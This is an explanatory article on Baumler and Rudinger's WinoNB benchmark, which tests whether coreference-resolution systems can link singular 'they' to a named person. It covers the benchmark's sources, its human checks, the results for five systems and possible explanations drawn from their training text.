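# Baumler and Rudinger's test of singular "they" in coreference resolution

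## Coreference resolution and singular "they" before 2021

In *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution* (2022), Connor Baumler and Rachel Rudinger of the University of Maryland tested whether software that links pronouns to people can link "they" to one named person. They ran five publicly available systems on sentences that mentioned both a named person and a group. The systems overwhelmingly linked "they" to the group, even where only the person made sense.

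### Coreference resolution

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "Victoria Chen went home because she was tired", the name and the pronoun refer to one woman, so a correct system puts them in the same cluster. "Victoria Chen" is the antecedent, the earlier word or phrase that the pronoun refers to. Programs that translate text, answer questions or hold a conversation all depend on such links. A textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, describes the translation of a Spanish news article about a female professor. Spanish lets a writer drop the pronoun, so a translation program has to work out from the previous sentence who is speaking. The program got this wrong and wrote "he".

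A coreference system has to find the mentions (the words and phrases that refer to something) and group those that refer to the same thing. Newer systems usually do both together. In one common design, the program gives each earlier mention a probability of being the current mention's antecedent. It also gives a probability to a dummy entry that stands for "no antecedent", then chooses the most probable option. A system can therefore fail on a pronoun by overlooking it, by linking it to the wrong mention, or by finding it and linking it to nothing.

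An English pronoun generally agrees in number with its antecedent, so "she" cannot normally refer to "the chefs". Some early programs made this a fixed rule. A simplified version of the 1978 Hobbs algorithm searches the noun phrases near a pronoun in a set order and takes the first one that agrees with it in number, gender and person. Jurafsky and Martin warn against enforcing number too strictly, because writers use "they" for a single company, such as IBM, and for single people. A program that treats "they" as strictly plural will never link it to a single person.

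### Three uses of "they"

Plural "they" refers to a group, as in "The nurses said they were tired". Singular generic "they" refers to one unspecified person, as in "Someone left their umbrella". Singular personal "they" refers to a specific, named person who uses that pronoun, as in "Riley left their umbrella".

The verb doesn't show whether "they" refers to one person or several. English speakers say "they are" in both cases, just as they say "you are" even to one person. Merriam-Webster's *A Note on the Nonbinary 'They'* points out that "you" was once only plural. Apart from the occasional "themself", readers and programs have to rely on context to tell singular "they" from plural.

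Plural "they" came into English from Old Norse in the 13th century, and the generic singular use followed about a century later. In Shakespeare's *The Comedy of Errors*, a character says that every man he meets greets him "As if I were their well-acquainted friend". Grammarians began to condemn the usage in the mid-18th century, and schools and style guides objected to it long afterward. The linguist Dennis Baron writes on a University of Illinois blog that the 1974 style manual of the National Education Association, an American teachers' organization, did not consider singular "they". The manual advised writers to make the sentence plural or drop the pronoun, and failing that to write "he or she".

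The personal use is much younger. The earliest example in the *Oxford English Dictionary* is a tweet from 2009, though the journal *American Speech* records an example from 2008. Most institutional acceptance came in the following decade. The American Dialect Society chose this sense of "they" as its word of the year for 2015. In September 2019, Merriam-Webster added it to its dictionary as the fourth sense of the word, according to Axios' *Merriam-Webster adds "they" as a nonbinary pronoun* (2019). Merriam-Webster made "they" its word of the year that December.

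The American Psychological Association (APA) publishes the *Publication Manual*, which governs the style of many academic journals. Its seventh edition, released in October 2019, approves generic "they" and also instructs authors to use the pronoun that a person uses, including "they". Out's *The American Psychological Association has endorsed the use of the singular "they"* (2019) quotes an APA blog post requiring writers to use "they" for a person who uses that pronoun.

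Formal approval of both singular uses did not make them equally accepted. Some English speakers who readily say "someone left their umbrella" still find "Riley left their umbrella" ungrammatical. In reading experiments by Foertsch and Gernsbacher in 1997, participants read "they" as quickly as a stereotype-matching "he" or "she" when it referred to nobody in particular, but more slowly when it referred to a specific person whose gender the writer presumably knew. Those experiments predate most of the change in usage, so they are a poor guide to readers today. Software can also learn from dated text. Baumler and Rudinger observe that a model trained only on old newspaper articles has probably seen no singular "they" of either kind, and that even recent text may lack it if editors applied a conservative style guide.

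### Winograd schemas and the Winogender test

Researchers who wanted to know how systems handle a particular pronoun needed sentences in which grammar alone did not settle the answer. They took the form from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who in 1972 discussed this pair:

- The city council denied the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.
- The city council denied the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence.

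Most readers take "they" to mean the council in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. The grammar allows either reading in both sentences, so readers rely on what they know about councils and protests.

A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which a small change switches a pronoun's antecedent. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a set of them as a challenge for artificial intelligence. The problems were meant to be easy for people and hard for any program that relied on simple word associations. Jurafsky and Martin report that language models trained on large amounts of text later solved a large share of the original set. The format remained useful for testing how a single feature affects the answer, because the sentences in each pair differ so little.

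Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, varied the gender of the pronoun. They had noticed that a widely used Stanford program linked "his" and "their" to "the surgeon" in a sentence where it would not link "her". To find out how general the problem was, they wrote the Winogender schemas. Each sentence mentions a person by occupation, a second person, and a pronoun that refers to one of the two. One pair opens with "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though" and then ends in one of two ways:

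- "she/he/they knew it was too late"
- "she/he/they was/were already dead"

The pronoun refers to the paramedic in the first sentence and to the passenger in the second, whichever pronoun appears. The team covered 60 occupations and wrote two templates for each, one in which the pronoun refers to the worker and one in which it refers to the other person. Each of the 120 templates had six versions, which combined a female, male or neutral pronoun with a second person who was either described ("the passenger") or called "someone". That makes 720 sentences, 240 of them with "they".

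The test works only if people agree on the answers, so the team asked ten crowdworkers about each sentence. Of the 7,200 responses, 94.9% matched the intended answer. The majority chose the intended answer for 718 of the 720 sentences. Both exceptions contained "they", but two sentences are too few to prove much, and the majority chose the intended answer for the other 238 sentences with "they". When the context was clear, people could connect "they" with one worker or one passenger.

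The team tested three systems from successive generations of the technology. One used hand-written rules, one was a statistical model, and one was a neural network. The table gives the share of pronouns of each kind that each system linked to the occupation.

| System | Male pronouns | Female pronouns | Neutral pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 72% | 29% | 1% |
| Statistical | 71% | 63% | 50% |
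| Neural | 87% | 80% | 36% |

The occupation is the right answer in exactly half of the sentences, so a perfect system would show 50% in every cell. These figures do not measure accuracy, however, because a system could also reach 50% with links in the wrong sentences, as the statistical system may have done for neutral pronouns. Changing only "he" to "she" should not have affected the answer, but it did in 68% of pairs for the rule-based system, 28% for the statistical one and 13% for the neural one.

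The paper focused on the differences between male and female pronouns, which followed stereotypes about jobs. For example, women held 38.5% of manager jobs in the United States but made up about 5% of the managers mentioned in a large collection of web news, and none of the three systems ever treated a manager as female. Rudinger and colleagues cautioned that such a test can reveal bias in a system, but a good score does not prove that the system has none.

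The systems handled neutral pronouns differently, often linking them to neither person. The team suggested in a single sentence that the "number ambiguity" of "they" might be the reason. This is plausible because all three systems drew on a shared list of English nouns that records each noun's gender and how often it is singular or plural, so they could have treated "the paramedic" and "they" as a mismatch. But the team focused on men and women and did not test the idea. WinoBias, a similar test from the same year that later supplied sentences for WinoNB, had no neutral pronouns.

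### MAP and GICoref

*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2020, was the first large study to focus on people who use pronouns other than "he" and "she". Cao and Daumé first checked how their field had treated such pronouns. Of the 14 coreference papers in their sample to which the question applied, only one considered neopronouns (newer pronouns such as xe/xem/xyr) or "they" for a specific person.

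Cao and Daumé then built two datasets. MAP, short for "Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun", consists of Wikipedia passages with one marked pronoun and two names that it might refer to. They removed clues to gender from these passages, a procedure called ablation. They replaced "he" and "she" with neutral pronouns, full names with an initial and a random surname, and words such as "sister" with words such as "sibling", and they deleted titles such as "Mrs.". Hiding the gender of the pronoun significantly lowered the accuracy of human annotators. Accuracy also fell sharply for five coreference systems, which were less accurate than the annotators to begin with. So both the annotators and the systems had been using gender to choose between the names. MAP measures the effect of removing gender clues, but it does not test whether a system takes "they" as singular.

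GICoref, the Gender Inclusive Coreference dataset, comes closer. Its 95 complete documents are Wikipedia articles about nonbinary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction used with the writers' permission. Of the pronouns, 35% are "they", 27% are "he", 20% are "she", and 18% are neopronouns. Some of the people described change their name or pronouns partway through a document. Cao and Daumé each marked up every document, and agreement between their two versions was high, at 92% on the measure they also used to score the systems.

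That measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a system's links that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct links that it finds). The five systems scored between 32.5% and 34.3% on GICoref. The Stanford neural system scored 34.2%, compared with about 60% on the standard test of the period, which came from OntoNotes, the annotated text collection used to train most English coreference systems. Every system had lower recall than precision. The Hugging Face system, for instance, had a precision of 68.8% and a recall of 22.3%.

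The drop may not be due to "they", because an F1 score covers all the names and pronouns in a document together. Fan fiction also differs greatly in style from newswire, so a system might do badly on it for reasons unrelated to pronouns.

Cao and Daumé separately measured how many pronouns each system detected, whether or not it linked them correctly. Every system detected at least 95% of the "he" and "she" pronouns. The average was around 90% for "they" and around 13% for neopronouns, and two of the systems detected no neopronouns.

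The 90% detection rate for "they" does not show that systems can resolve its singular use. "They" is one of the most common pronouns in English, and a system that knew only the plural use would still recognize it as a pronoun. Given "The paramedics spoke to Riley, who said they felt dizzy", such a system could detect "they" but link it to the paramedics instead of Riley, and it would still get full credit for detection. The detection rate is more informative for neopronouns, since a system that does not recognize "xyr" as a pronoun cannot link it to anyone.

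### What these tests left open

By 2020, there was good evidence that coreference systems did badly with "they", but little evidence about why. Winogender could not show whether the systems preferred the plural reading, because both candidates in every sentence were individuals. A system that required a plural antecedent might leave the pronoun unlinked, as the systems often did, but a system could also do this for other reasons, such as the missing gender clue. A correct link would not have shown much either, since the system might have linked "they" to the paramedic only because no group was available. Winogender also did not test the personal use of "they", because no one in its sentences has a name.

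GICoref includes named people who use "they", in text that was not written to test coreference systems. But its documents vary in length, style, subject and the number of people they mention, and nobody had arranged them so that "they" could refer to either a named person or a group while everything else stayed fixed. When a system linked "they" to the wrong mention, reading the pronoun as plural was therefore only one of several possible causes.

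## Why the authors wanted a new test, and how they built it in 2021

Baumler and Rudinger tested this choice between a named person and a group because, they argued, misreading singular "they" can harm people who use the pronoun. They acknowledged that the error may seem trivial to people who don't.

### Errors as a form of harm

Their argument relies on a distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes opportunities or resources, such as jobs or credit, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favorably than others, demeans it or fails to recognize that it exists. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, used this distinction to sort 146 papers on bias in language technology, 20 of which dealt with coreference resolution. They counted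 a difference in a system's performance between social groups as a representational harm. They also urged researchers to treat representational harms as wrong in themselves.

Baumler and Rudinger apply this to pronouns. If coreference systems work worse for nonbinary people who use "they" than for people who use "he" or "she", the difference is itself a representational harm. It can lead to allocational harm when other software relies on the output. Their example is a program that ranks authors by how often other texts cite them. Writers often name an author once and then use a pronoun, so a program that fails to link the pronoun to the name would undercount that author's citations.

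The example comes from *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 19 people, mostly nonbinary, who were familiar with AI, and asked them to try a coreference system online. Sixteen of them could see or think of a bad outcome for nonbinary people. One respondent typed in that Alice Smith plays for the soccer team, followed by "They scored the most goals of any player last season." The system linked "they" to the team, although the sentence describes a player. WinoNB tests for the same kind of error.

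The citation ranking, by contrast, was hypothetical, and the respondent who suggested it was thinking of a person who uses xe/xem, a pronoun that WinoNB cannot test. Other hypothetical cases in the survey fit "they" better. Hiring software might credit a nonbinary applicant's achievements to a group or an employer, and a search of legal texts might overlook discrimination by failing to connect "they" with a specific person. All but two of the respondents were white, and all knew something about AI. The survey is useful for identifying possible problems, but it cannot measure how often they occur.

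Dev and colleagues also tested how well BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, chooses pronouns. They gave it a sentence such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment" and had it supply the pronoun that began the next sentence. It chose correctly 86% of the time for "he", 79% for "she" and 52% for "they", and never for "xe" or "ze". The template printed in the paper has "was" after the gap, which does not agree with "they". If the team kept that verb throughout, this mismatch may partly explain the lower score for "they".

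Baumler and Rudinger measured errors but not their consequences, and did not study a ranking program, a hiring tool or anyone affected by one. Blodgett and colleagues had criticized the same omission across the field. Of the 146 papers they reviewed, 30 cited allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. This criticism applies only partly to Baumler and Rudinger, because they regard unequal performance as harmful in itself.

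Even so, WinoNB does not directly measure the inequality they describe. It has no sentences with "he" or "she", so it compares singular "they" with plural "they" rather than with the pronouns other people use. Systems would probably do much better with "he" or "she". In a sentence about paramedics who tried to help Riley even though "she" was already dead, the pronoun cannot refer to the paramedics, so a system needs only basic grammar to choose Riley.

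### From one paramedic to several

Baumler and Rudinger made WinoNB by rewriting sentences from older tests. In the Winogender pair about the paramedic and the passenger, they turned the paramedic into a group and gave the passenger a name. This made the wording odd, since several paramedics would not normally perform CPR on one person together, so they changed the verb as well. Both new sentences begin "The paramedics tried to help Riley even though they", and they end in one of two ways:

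- "knew it was too late" (the paramedics)
- "were already dead" (Riley)

Since "were" fits both readings, a reader has to work out that dead paramedics could not have tried to help anyone.

WinoNB keeps Winogender's occupations only because they make the answer clearer. In a sentence about paramedics and Riley, for example, the paramedics are more likely to have known it was too late to save someone, because they are trained to judge that. If the sentence said "some people" instead of naming the occupation, either those people or Riley might have known.

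Some sentences needed a different fix. "The physicians warned Riley that they needed to get more rest" sounds as if the doctors all spoke at once, so Baumler and Rudinger changed the opening to "Several physicians", since Riley could have heard the advice from different doctors at different times. The researchers also dropped sentences about animals and objects, and situations that made no sense with one person and one group.

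In the finished templates, "they" refers to the individual in 2,038 cases and to the group in 2,039. A system that always chose the group would therefore score about 50% overall while getting every singular "they" wrong. Baumler and Rudinger avoid this problem by scoring the singular and plural sentences separately.

### Where the 4,077 templates came from

Baumler and Rudinger, in *WinoNB Dataset*, the datasheet that accompanies the test, list four sources.

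| Source | What the original tested | WinoNB templates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender (2018) | Gender stereotypes, with one occupation per sentence | 120 | 3% |
| WinoBias (2018) | Gender stereotypes, with two occupations per sentence | 3,722 | 91% |
| Winograd Schema Challenge, or WSC (2012) | Everyday knowledge | 87 | 2% |
| Definite Pronoun Resolution, or DPR (2012) | Hard pronouns that require knowledge of the world | 148 | 4% |

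Zhao, Wang and colleagues presented WinoBias in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (2018). It has 3,160 sentences, each mentioning two of 40 occupations. The team compared how well systems linked "he" and "she" to occupations that fit gender stereotypes and to occupations that did not. Across three systems, the F1 scores differed by an average of 21.1 points.

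Having two occupations in each sentence made WinoBias especially productive, because either one could become the named person. The datasheet shows how a pair about a carpenter and a teacher could produce four WinoNB sentences:

| WinoNB sentence | Intended antecedent |
|---|---|
| "The carpenters met with Riley so that they could fix the cabinets" | The carpenters |
| "The carpenters met with Riley so that they could ask science questions" | Riley |
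| "Riley met with the teachers so that they could fix the cabinets" | Riley |
| "Riley met with the teachers so that they could ask science questions" | The teachers |

This example also shows a weakness of the method. In the original pair, the teacher's job helps the reader work out who asks about science. Replacing the teacher with Riley removes that clue, so the reader has to assume that carpenters are unlikely to have science questions. The carpenters and Riley might even have questions together, but the test does not allow that answer. The paramedic sentences are much less ambiguous.

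Other WinoBias sentences are clearer because grammar determines what the pronoun refers to. In the invented example "The carpenters called Riley and then paid them for the photographs," "them" cannot mean the carpenters, since English would then require "themselves". The WinoNB files mark sentences of this type so researchers can score them separately.

WinoBias supplies 91% of the templates, so it largely determines any overall score. A system could get every WSC and DPR sentence wrong and lose less than six percentage points. The number of templates also overstates the variety of the test. If each WinoBias pair produced four sentences, the 3,722 templates come from about 930 pairs, and sentences from the same pair share most of their words.

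### Fifteen names and "someone"

Each template has a slot for the individual, which Baumler and Rudinger filled with 15 names in turn. Language models do not treat all names alike, so results from a single name could have been misleading. They took the names from 2013 data on American babies:

- feminine: Sophia, Emma, Olivia, Isabella and Ava
- masculine: Noah, Jacob, Liam, Mason and William
- neutral: Casey, Riley, Jessie, Jackie and Avery

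At least 99.8% of the babies with each feminine name were assigned female at birth, compared with less than 0.5% for each masculine name. A name counted as neutral only if neither sex made up more than 70% of the babies. Using all three types of name allowed Baumler and Rudinger to check whether systems were less likely to link "they" to William than to Riley. Putting 15 names into 4,077 templates produces 61,155 sentences, but sentences that differ only in the name describe the same situation.

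They also made a version that tests the generic singular by replacing the name with "someone", as in "The paramedics tried to help someone even though they were already dead." If a system succeeds with "someone" but fails with "Riley", it can treat "they" as singular in some sentences but has trouble when "they" refers to a named person. If it fails with both, it may always treat "they" as plural.

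### How well people do on such sentences

A test like this is fair only if people can find the intended answers, so Baumler and Rudinger had one fluent English speaker, a graduate student, resolve the pronouns in 100 randomly chosen templates, 25 from each source. The student got 96 right. This check was much smaller than Winogender's, in which ten people judged every sentence.

Because the sample took equal numbers from each source, only 25 of the 100 templates came from WinoBias, which supplies most of the test. The student's accuracy on those 25 could have been anywhere from 84% to 100%, depending on how many of the four mistakes fell there. Baumler and Rudinger report neither the accuracy for each source nor whether the mistakes involved singular or plural "they". About half of a random sample should be singular, so even if all four mistakes were in singular sentences, the student resolved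 roughly nine in ten of those correctly. That is reassuring, but it is one person's performance, and people differ in how readily they accept singular "they".

Psychologists have studied those differences, though not with WinoNB's sentences. The 1997 reading experiments by Foertsch and Gernsbacher measured how quickly people read "they", but not whom they took it to mean. Arnold, Mayo and Dong asked readers directly in *My pronouns are they/them* (2021). Participants learned about three characters: Alex, who uses "they", Liz, who uses "she", and Will, who uses "he". They then read stories such as "Alex went running with Liz. They fell down" and said whether Alex had fallen alone or with Liz.

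In three experiments, half of the versions stated each character's pronouns at the start. In the others, participants could learn Alex's pronoun only from practice stories in which Alex appeared alone. The main analysis covered the 150 participants who took "they" as singular in all of those practice stories. The table shows how often these participants chose Alex alone in the test stories. It gives a range where more than one experiment used the same kind of story.

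| Story | Pronouns stated | Pronouns not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alex appears | 99% | 98% |
| Alex comes first, then another person | 37–50% | 11–22% |
| Another person comes first, then Alex | 30–31% | 1–10% |

When Alex was the only person in the story, these readers almost always understood "they" as Alex. They usually took the pronoun as plural if the story included a second person, even though they had already shown that they knew Alex's pronoun. The main analysis excluded another 33 people because they had chosen the plural reading at least once in the practice stories.

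In *Individual differences (or the lack of them) in comprehension of singular they*, Arnold, Mayo and Dong found no reliable link between familiarity with nonbinary people and singular answers when they combined their three experiments. However, their questions were rough and more than half of the participants knew no nonbinary people, so they could have missed a real effect.

Recent experience has a larger effect on how people read "they". Ye and Arnold (2026), in *People Adapt to Personal Singular They Through Exposure*, told 161 students that Alex uses "they" and played them a mix of clear and ambiguous stories. In the clear stories, the pronoun always referred to Alex for some students and always to two people for others. Students who heard the plural examples chose Alex alone in 27% of the ambiguous stories in one experiment and 29% in the other, while those who heard the singular examples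 did so in 53% and 48%. People therefore have no fixed rate of singular readings against which to judge a system.

None of these percentages is a human score on WinoNB. Arnold's stories deliberately allowed both answers, whereas WinoNB's sentences are supposed to rule one out. A 2023 experiment that Ye and Arnold describe is a closer comparison. Participants clicked on an object mentioned in a story, and the object's position on the screen left only one possible reading of "they". They took longer when that reading was singular, so people may find singular "they" harder to process even when the context settles the answer.

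The difficulty need not mean that readers consider the pronoun ungrammatical. *Distinct ERP signatures for singular "they" and gender violations* measured electrical activity in the brain and found that readers with a lot of exposure to singular "they" did not respond to it as they would to a grammatical error. An earlier experiment had found that even people familiar with nonbinary identities did respond to it that way, so the evidence is mixed.

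These experiments suggest that people, like software, tend to read "they" as plural. The surrounding words in WinoNB therefore have to make the right answer clear. Few people would conclude that the paramedics were dead, but many might decide that the carpenters had the science questions, and a system that gave the same answer would be marked wrong. Singular readings were also more common in Arnold's experiments when people were told that someone uses "they", but WinoNB never includes this information about Riley. A larger human check, with separate scores for singular and plural sentences, would show how many templates have this problem.

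### What WinoNB leaves out

Baumler and Rudinger say that WinoNB can show that a system is biased against nonbinary people, but not that it is free of such bias. A system that always links "they" to Riley may still fail people whose pronouns or names the test omits. Zhao and colleagues had given a similar warning about WinoBias.

WinoNB cannot test neopronouns because the method depends on a word that can be either singular or plural. "Xe" could not refer to a group of paramedics, so a system would not have to choose between two possible referents. The test also leaves out people who use more than one set of pronouns. A system might connect Riley with "they" in one sentence but fail to link both pronouns to Riley when a longer text switches between "they" and "she".

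The names are limited too. Baumler and Rudinger chose them from baby-name records because the data was easy to obtain, and they caution that gender-neutral names are not necessarily popular among nonbinary people. Many nonbinary people choose their own names, and Dev and colleagues note that these may be ordinary nouns, unusual spellings or single letters. One program in their survey failed to recognize "A Boyd" as a person. WinoNB's names are all familiar, so a system might do worse with the names that nonbinary people use.

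Porada (2025) found in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* that different coreference tests can rank the same systems differently. The system that does best on WinoNB's short, artificial sentences may therefore not do best on a magazine profile of a nonbinary person. Baumler and Rudinger present WinoNB as a complement to collections of natural text such as GICoref.

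Some sentences may contain mistakes. A program changed the verbs to fit "they", and Baumler then corrected errors by hand. A leftover "they was" could confuse a system or show it that the pronoun is singular. "Her" was also hard to replace, since it becomes "them" in "paid her" but "their" in "her work", and only Winogender marks the difference. Baumler and Rudinger corrected these forms by hand too, but they expect that some errors remain and do not estimate how many.

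## What the five systems did in 2022, and why

Three of the five systems that Baumler and Rudinger tested almost never linked "they" to the named person. The other two, BERT and SpanBERT, did so more often but also made more mistakes when "they" referred to the group.

### The five systems

Developers often build a coreference system in two stages. In pretraining, a program picks up general patterns from a large amount of ordinary text. It then learns coreference from a smaller collection in which people have marked the correct links. All five systems learned coreference from OntoNotes, which has about a million words of English from news, magazines, broadcasts, conversations, websites and the New Testament. The systems differed in design and pretraining text.

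*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mention-Ranking Coreference Models* (Clark and Manning, 2016) describes a neural network that scores each earlier mention as a possible antecedent and picks the best one. Training penalized a wrong link more heavily if it lowered the score for the whole document more. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. The system follows the training method of a companion paper, *Improving Coreference Resolution by Learning Entity-Level Distributed Representations* (Clark and Manning, 2016), which started with vectors from Gigaword, a large archive of news text. The AI company Hugging Face released an extended version of the system in 2017.

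*Higher-order Coreference Resolution with Coarse-to-fine Inference* (Lee, He and Zettlemoyer, 2018) describes the system that Baumler and Rudinger call End-to-End. The system finds mentions and links them in a single network. It uses pretrained vectors from GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and ELMo, which computes a word's vector from the sentence it appears in.

*BERT for Coreference Resolution* (Joshi, Levy and colleagues, 2019) kept End-to-End's method of scoring links but switched to BERT, a language model pretrained on books and English Wikipedia, to read the text. *SpanBERT* (Joshi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) kept the same pretraining text but changed the exercise from filling in individual missing words or parts of words to filling in missing runs of neighboring words, about four on average. Baumler and Rudinger tested the smaller "base" version of each.

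### Accuracy on the three uses of "they"

The table shows how often each system found the right antecedent. The last column is for the version with "someone" in place of a name.

| System | Singular personal | Plural | Singular generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Manning | 1.0% | 95.6% | 1.1% |
| Hugging Face | 1.3% | 98.8% | 2.0% |
| End-to-End | 0.8% | 98.4% | 41.6% |
| BERT | 14.5% | 84.6% | 61.8% |
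| SpanBERT | 6.7% | 92.4% | 49.0% |
| Average | 4.9% | 94.0% | 31.1% |

Baumler and Rudinger report that the systems were on average 94.8% less likely to resolve singular personal "they" correctly than plural "they". This is the relative drop between the averages in the bottom row, from 94.0% for plural "they" to 4.9% for singular. The large share of templates from WinoBias has little effect on the figure, which would be 95.0% if the four sources counted equally.

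Almost all the errors were plural readings, in which the system linked "they" to the group instead of the person. BERT got 85.5% of the singular personal sentences wrong, and about 94% of those errors were links to the group. In the remaining errors, which made up 5.15% of the sentences, it linked "they" to something unrelated or left it unlinked. That 5.15% was more than double the average for the five systems. Winogender could not have revealed this preference for the group, because its sentences contained no group.

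The systems did better with "someone" than with a name. Baumler and Rudinger report that the systems were 6.4 times as likely to resolve singular generic "they" correctly as singular personal "they" (31.1% versus 4.9%). However, no single system scored close to 31%. Clark and Manning's system and Hugging Face's extension of it did almost as badly with "someone" as with a name, while the other three scored between 42% and 62%. End-to-End's generic score was about 50 times its personal score.

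The ratio of 6.4 also depends heavily on WinoBias. End-to-End, BERT and SpanBERT had their best generic scores on its sentences. BERT, for instance, got 64.5% of them right but only 20.9% of those from the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC). If the four sources counted equally, the generic average would fall to 19% and the ratio to about 4.

It is also unclear how much the generic scores reflect understanding. A system that linked "they" to "someone" in every sentence would score 100% on the singular generic sentences and fail every plural one. Baumler and Rudinger do not give a separate plural score for the version of the test with "someone", so BERT's 61.8% may partly reflect a tendency to choose "someone" regardless of context.

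### Whether BERT could tell singular from plural

The same problem affects the sentences with names, but plural scores are available for these. Averaging each system's singular personal and plural scores, which Baumler and Rudinger do not do, is a useful check on whether the system uses the context. A system that always chose the group would average 50%. So would a system that ignored the context and picked the person in a random 15% of sentences, because it would score 15% on the singular sentences and 85% on the plural ones. The table shows each system's average for the whole test and for the 120 templates from Winogender.

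| System | All templates | Winogender templates |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Manning | 48% | 49% |
| Hugging Face | 50% | 51% |
| End-to-End | 50% | 48% |
| BERT | 50% | 57% |
| SpanBERT | 50% | 54% |

Across the whole test, none of the systems did better than one that always chose the group. BERT scored 13.7 percentage points higher than End-to-End on singular sentences and 13.8 points lower on plural ones. It linked "they" to a person more often, but was not clearly better at telling when "they" was singular. By comparison, the graduate student who checked 100 of the templates got 96 right.

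BERT's average slightly understates its ability, because leaving a pronoun unlinked lowers the score without favoring either reading. BERT linked "they" to the group in about 80% of the singular sentences and 85% of the plural ones, so the context seems to have had only a small effect on its answers.

The effect was larger in the Winogender templates. BERT linked "they" to the person in 19.9% of the sentences where that was correct, and in at most 5.1% of those where it was wrong. SpanBERT did so in 9.0% of the sentences where it was correct, and almost never where it was wrong. Both systems must have used the meaning of some of these sentences.

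Scoring the sentences in pairs would give a clearer answer for the whole test. In the pair about the paramedics and Riley, a system that always chooses the paramedics gets exactly one sentence right. To get both right, it has to change its answer when only the ending changes. A system that guessed between the two at random would get 25% of pairs right. SpanBERT got 24.3% of pairs right when Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) later scored it this way in *WinoPron*, on sentences about two individuals.

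Baumler and Rudinger do not report pair scores, but their figures set limits on them. In the Winogender templates, BERT got 19.9% of the singular sentences and 94.9% of the plural ones right, so it got both sentences right in about 15% to 20% of the pairs. The lower limit assumes that every plural mistake fell in a pair whose singular sentence BERT got right. For the test as a whole, the same reasoning gives a range of zero to 14.5%.

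Fifteen percent of the 60 Winogender pairs is only nine pairs, so this is weak evidence of a general ability. BERT also averaged 55% on the 148 templates from the Definite Pronoun Resolution set (DPR), but it averaged 50% on those from WSC and 49% on those from WinoBias. The WinoBias result may be partly due to unclear sentences, such as one where the reader must decide whether Riley or the carpenters had questions about science. Baumler and Rudinger do not report a separate score for the WinoBias sentences that can be resolved from grammar alone. Failure on those sentences would indicate a more basic problem than poor knowledge of occupations.

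### Masculine names

Baumler and Rudinger also compared results for feminine, masculine and neutral names, and found small differences. BERT was about 7.5% more likely to make a mistake in the Winogender templates when the person had a masculine name, such as William, than a feminine or neutral one. Where a system's results differed significantly between types of name, it generally did worst at linking singular "they" to masculine names.

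Baumler and Rudinger suggest that the systems may associate masculine names with "he" more strongly than they associate feminine names with "she". That would explain why feminine names caused no more trouble than neutral ones. But each group had only five names, so one unusual name, such as Mason, which is also a trade, could have affected the result. Baumler and Rudinger also made many comparisons between systems, sources and types of name, and do not mention correcting for the chance that some would look significant by accident.

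The name's gender cannot explain most of the failures. If the systems failed on singular "they" mainly because they associated William with "he" and Emma with "she", they should have done much better with Riley, a gender-neutral name.

### Training text as an explanation

Baumler and Rudinger attribute the failures mainly to the systems' training text, which probably contained little or no singular personal "they". To check this, they read 100 OntoNotes sentences containing "they" or "them" and found no examples of it. A few sentences used "they" for an institution such as Kraft Foods. In many others, they could not tell from the sentence alone whether the pronoun was singular or plural, but nothing suggested that any writer meant a single person.

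A sample of 100 sentences can't rule out rare examples. If 3% of the sentences with "they" or "them" used the pronoun for a named person, a random sample of 100 would include no such sentences about one time in 20. A million words of English usually contain several thousand uses of "they" and "them", so even a rate of 1% could mean dozens of examples. Plural "they" would still be far more common, and a system that always treated "they" as plural would rarely lose points on OntoNotes.

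Baumler and Rudinger speculate that BERT did better because it may have encountered the personal use of singular "they" in its pretraining data, which came from Wikipedia and books. Wikipedia has officially allowed and encouraged singular "they" since at least 2017. Baumler and Rudinger did not count examples in either source.

A comparison with End-to-End gives the idea some support. The BERT system scores links the same way, and the two had similar F1 scores on OntoNotes (73.9% for BERT and 73.0% for End-to-End). The large difference on WinoNB therefore probably comes from the part that processes the text. In End-to-End, much of that part's knowledge comes from ELMo. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, pretrained ELMo on about 30 million sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good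 News*, trace that benchmark to a collection of news articles from 2011, when singular personal "they" was very rare in print.

But BERT and ELMo differ in more than the text they learned from. BERT learned from passages of several hundred words, while ELMo learned from single sentences. Joshi and colleagues also adjusted all of BERT while training it on OntoNotes, whereas Peters and colleagues designed ELMo to stay fixed at that stage. Any of these differences could have affected how the systems handled "they". End-to-End also used GloVe vectors, and Lee and colleagues do not say what text those came from.

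The explanation could account for why End-to-End got 41.6% of the generic sentences right but only 0.8% of the personal ones. Generic "they" is centuries old, so news articles from before 2012 could easily have included sentences like "someone left their umbrella", even though those articles rarely used "they" for a named person.

Clark and Manning's system also started with vectors from news text, but it got only 1.1% of the generic sentences right, so exposure alone doesn't seem to be enough. One possible reason is that this system starts with the same vector for "they" in every sentence, while ELMo's vector changes with the surrounding words. A system may need both examples of singular "they" and a way to tell them apart from the plural.

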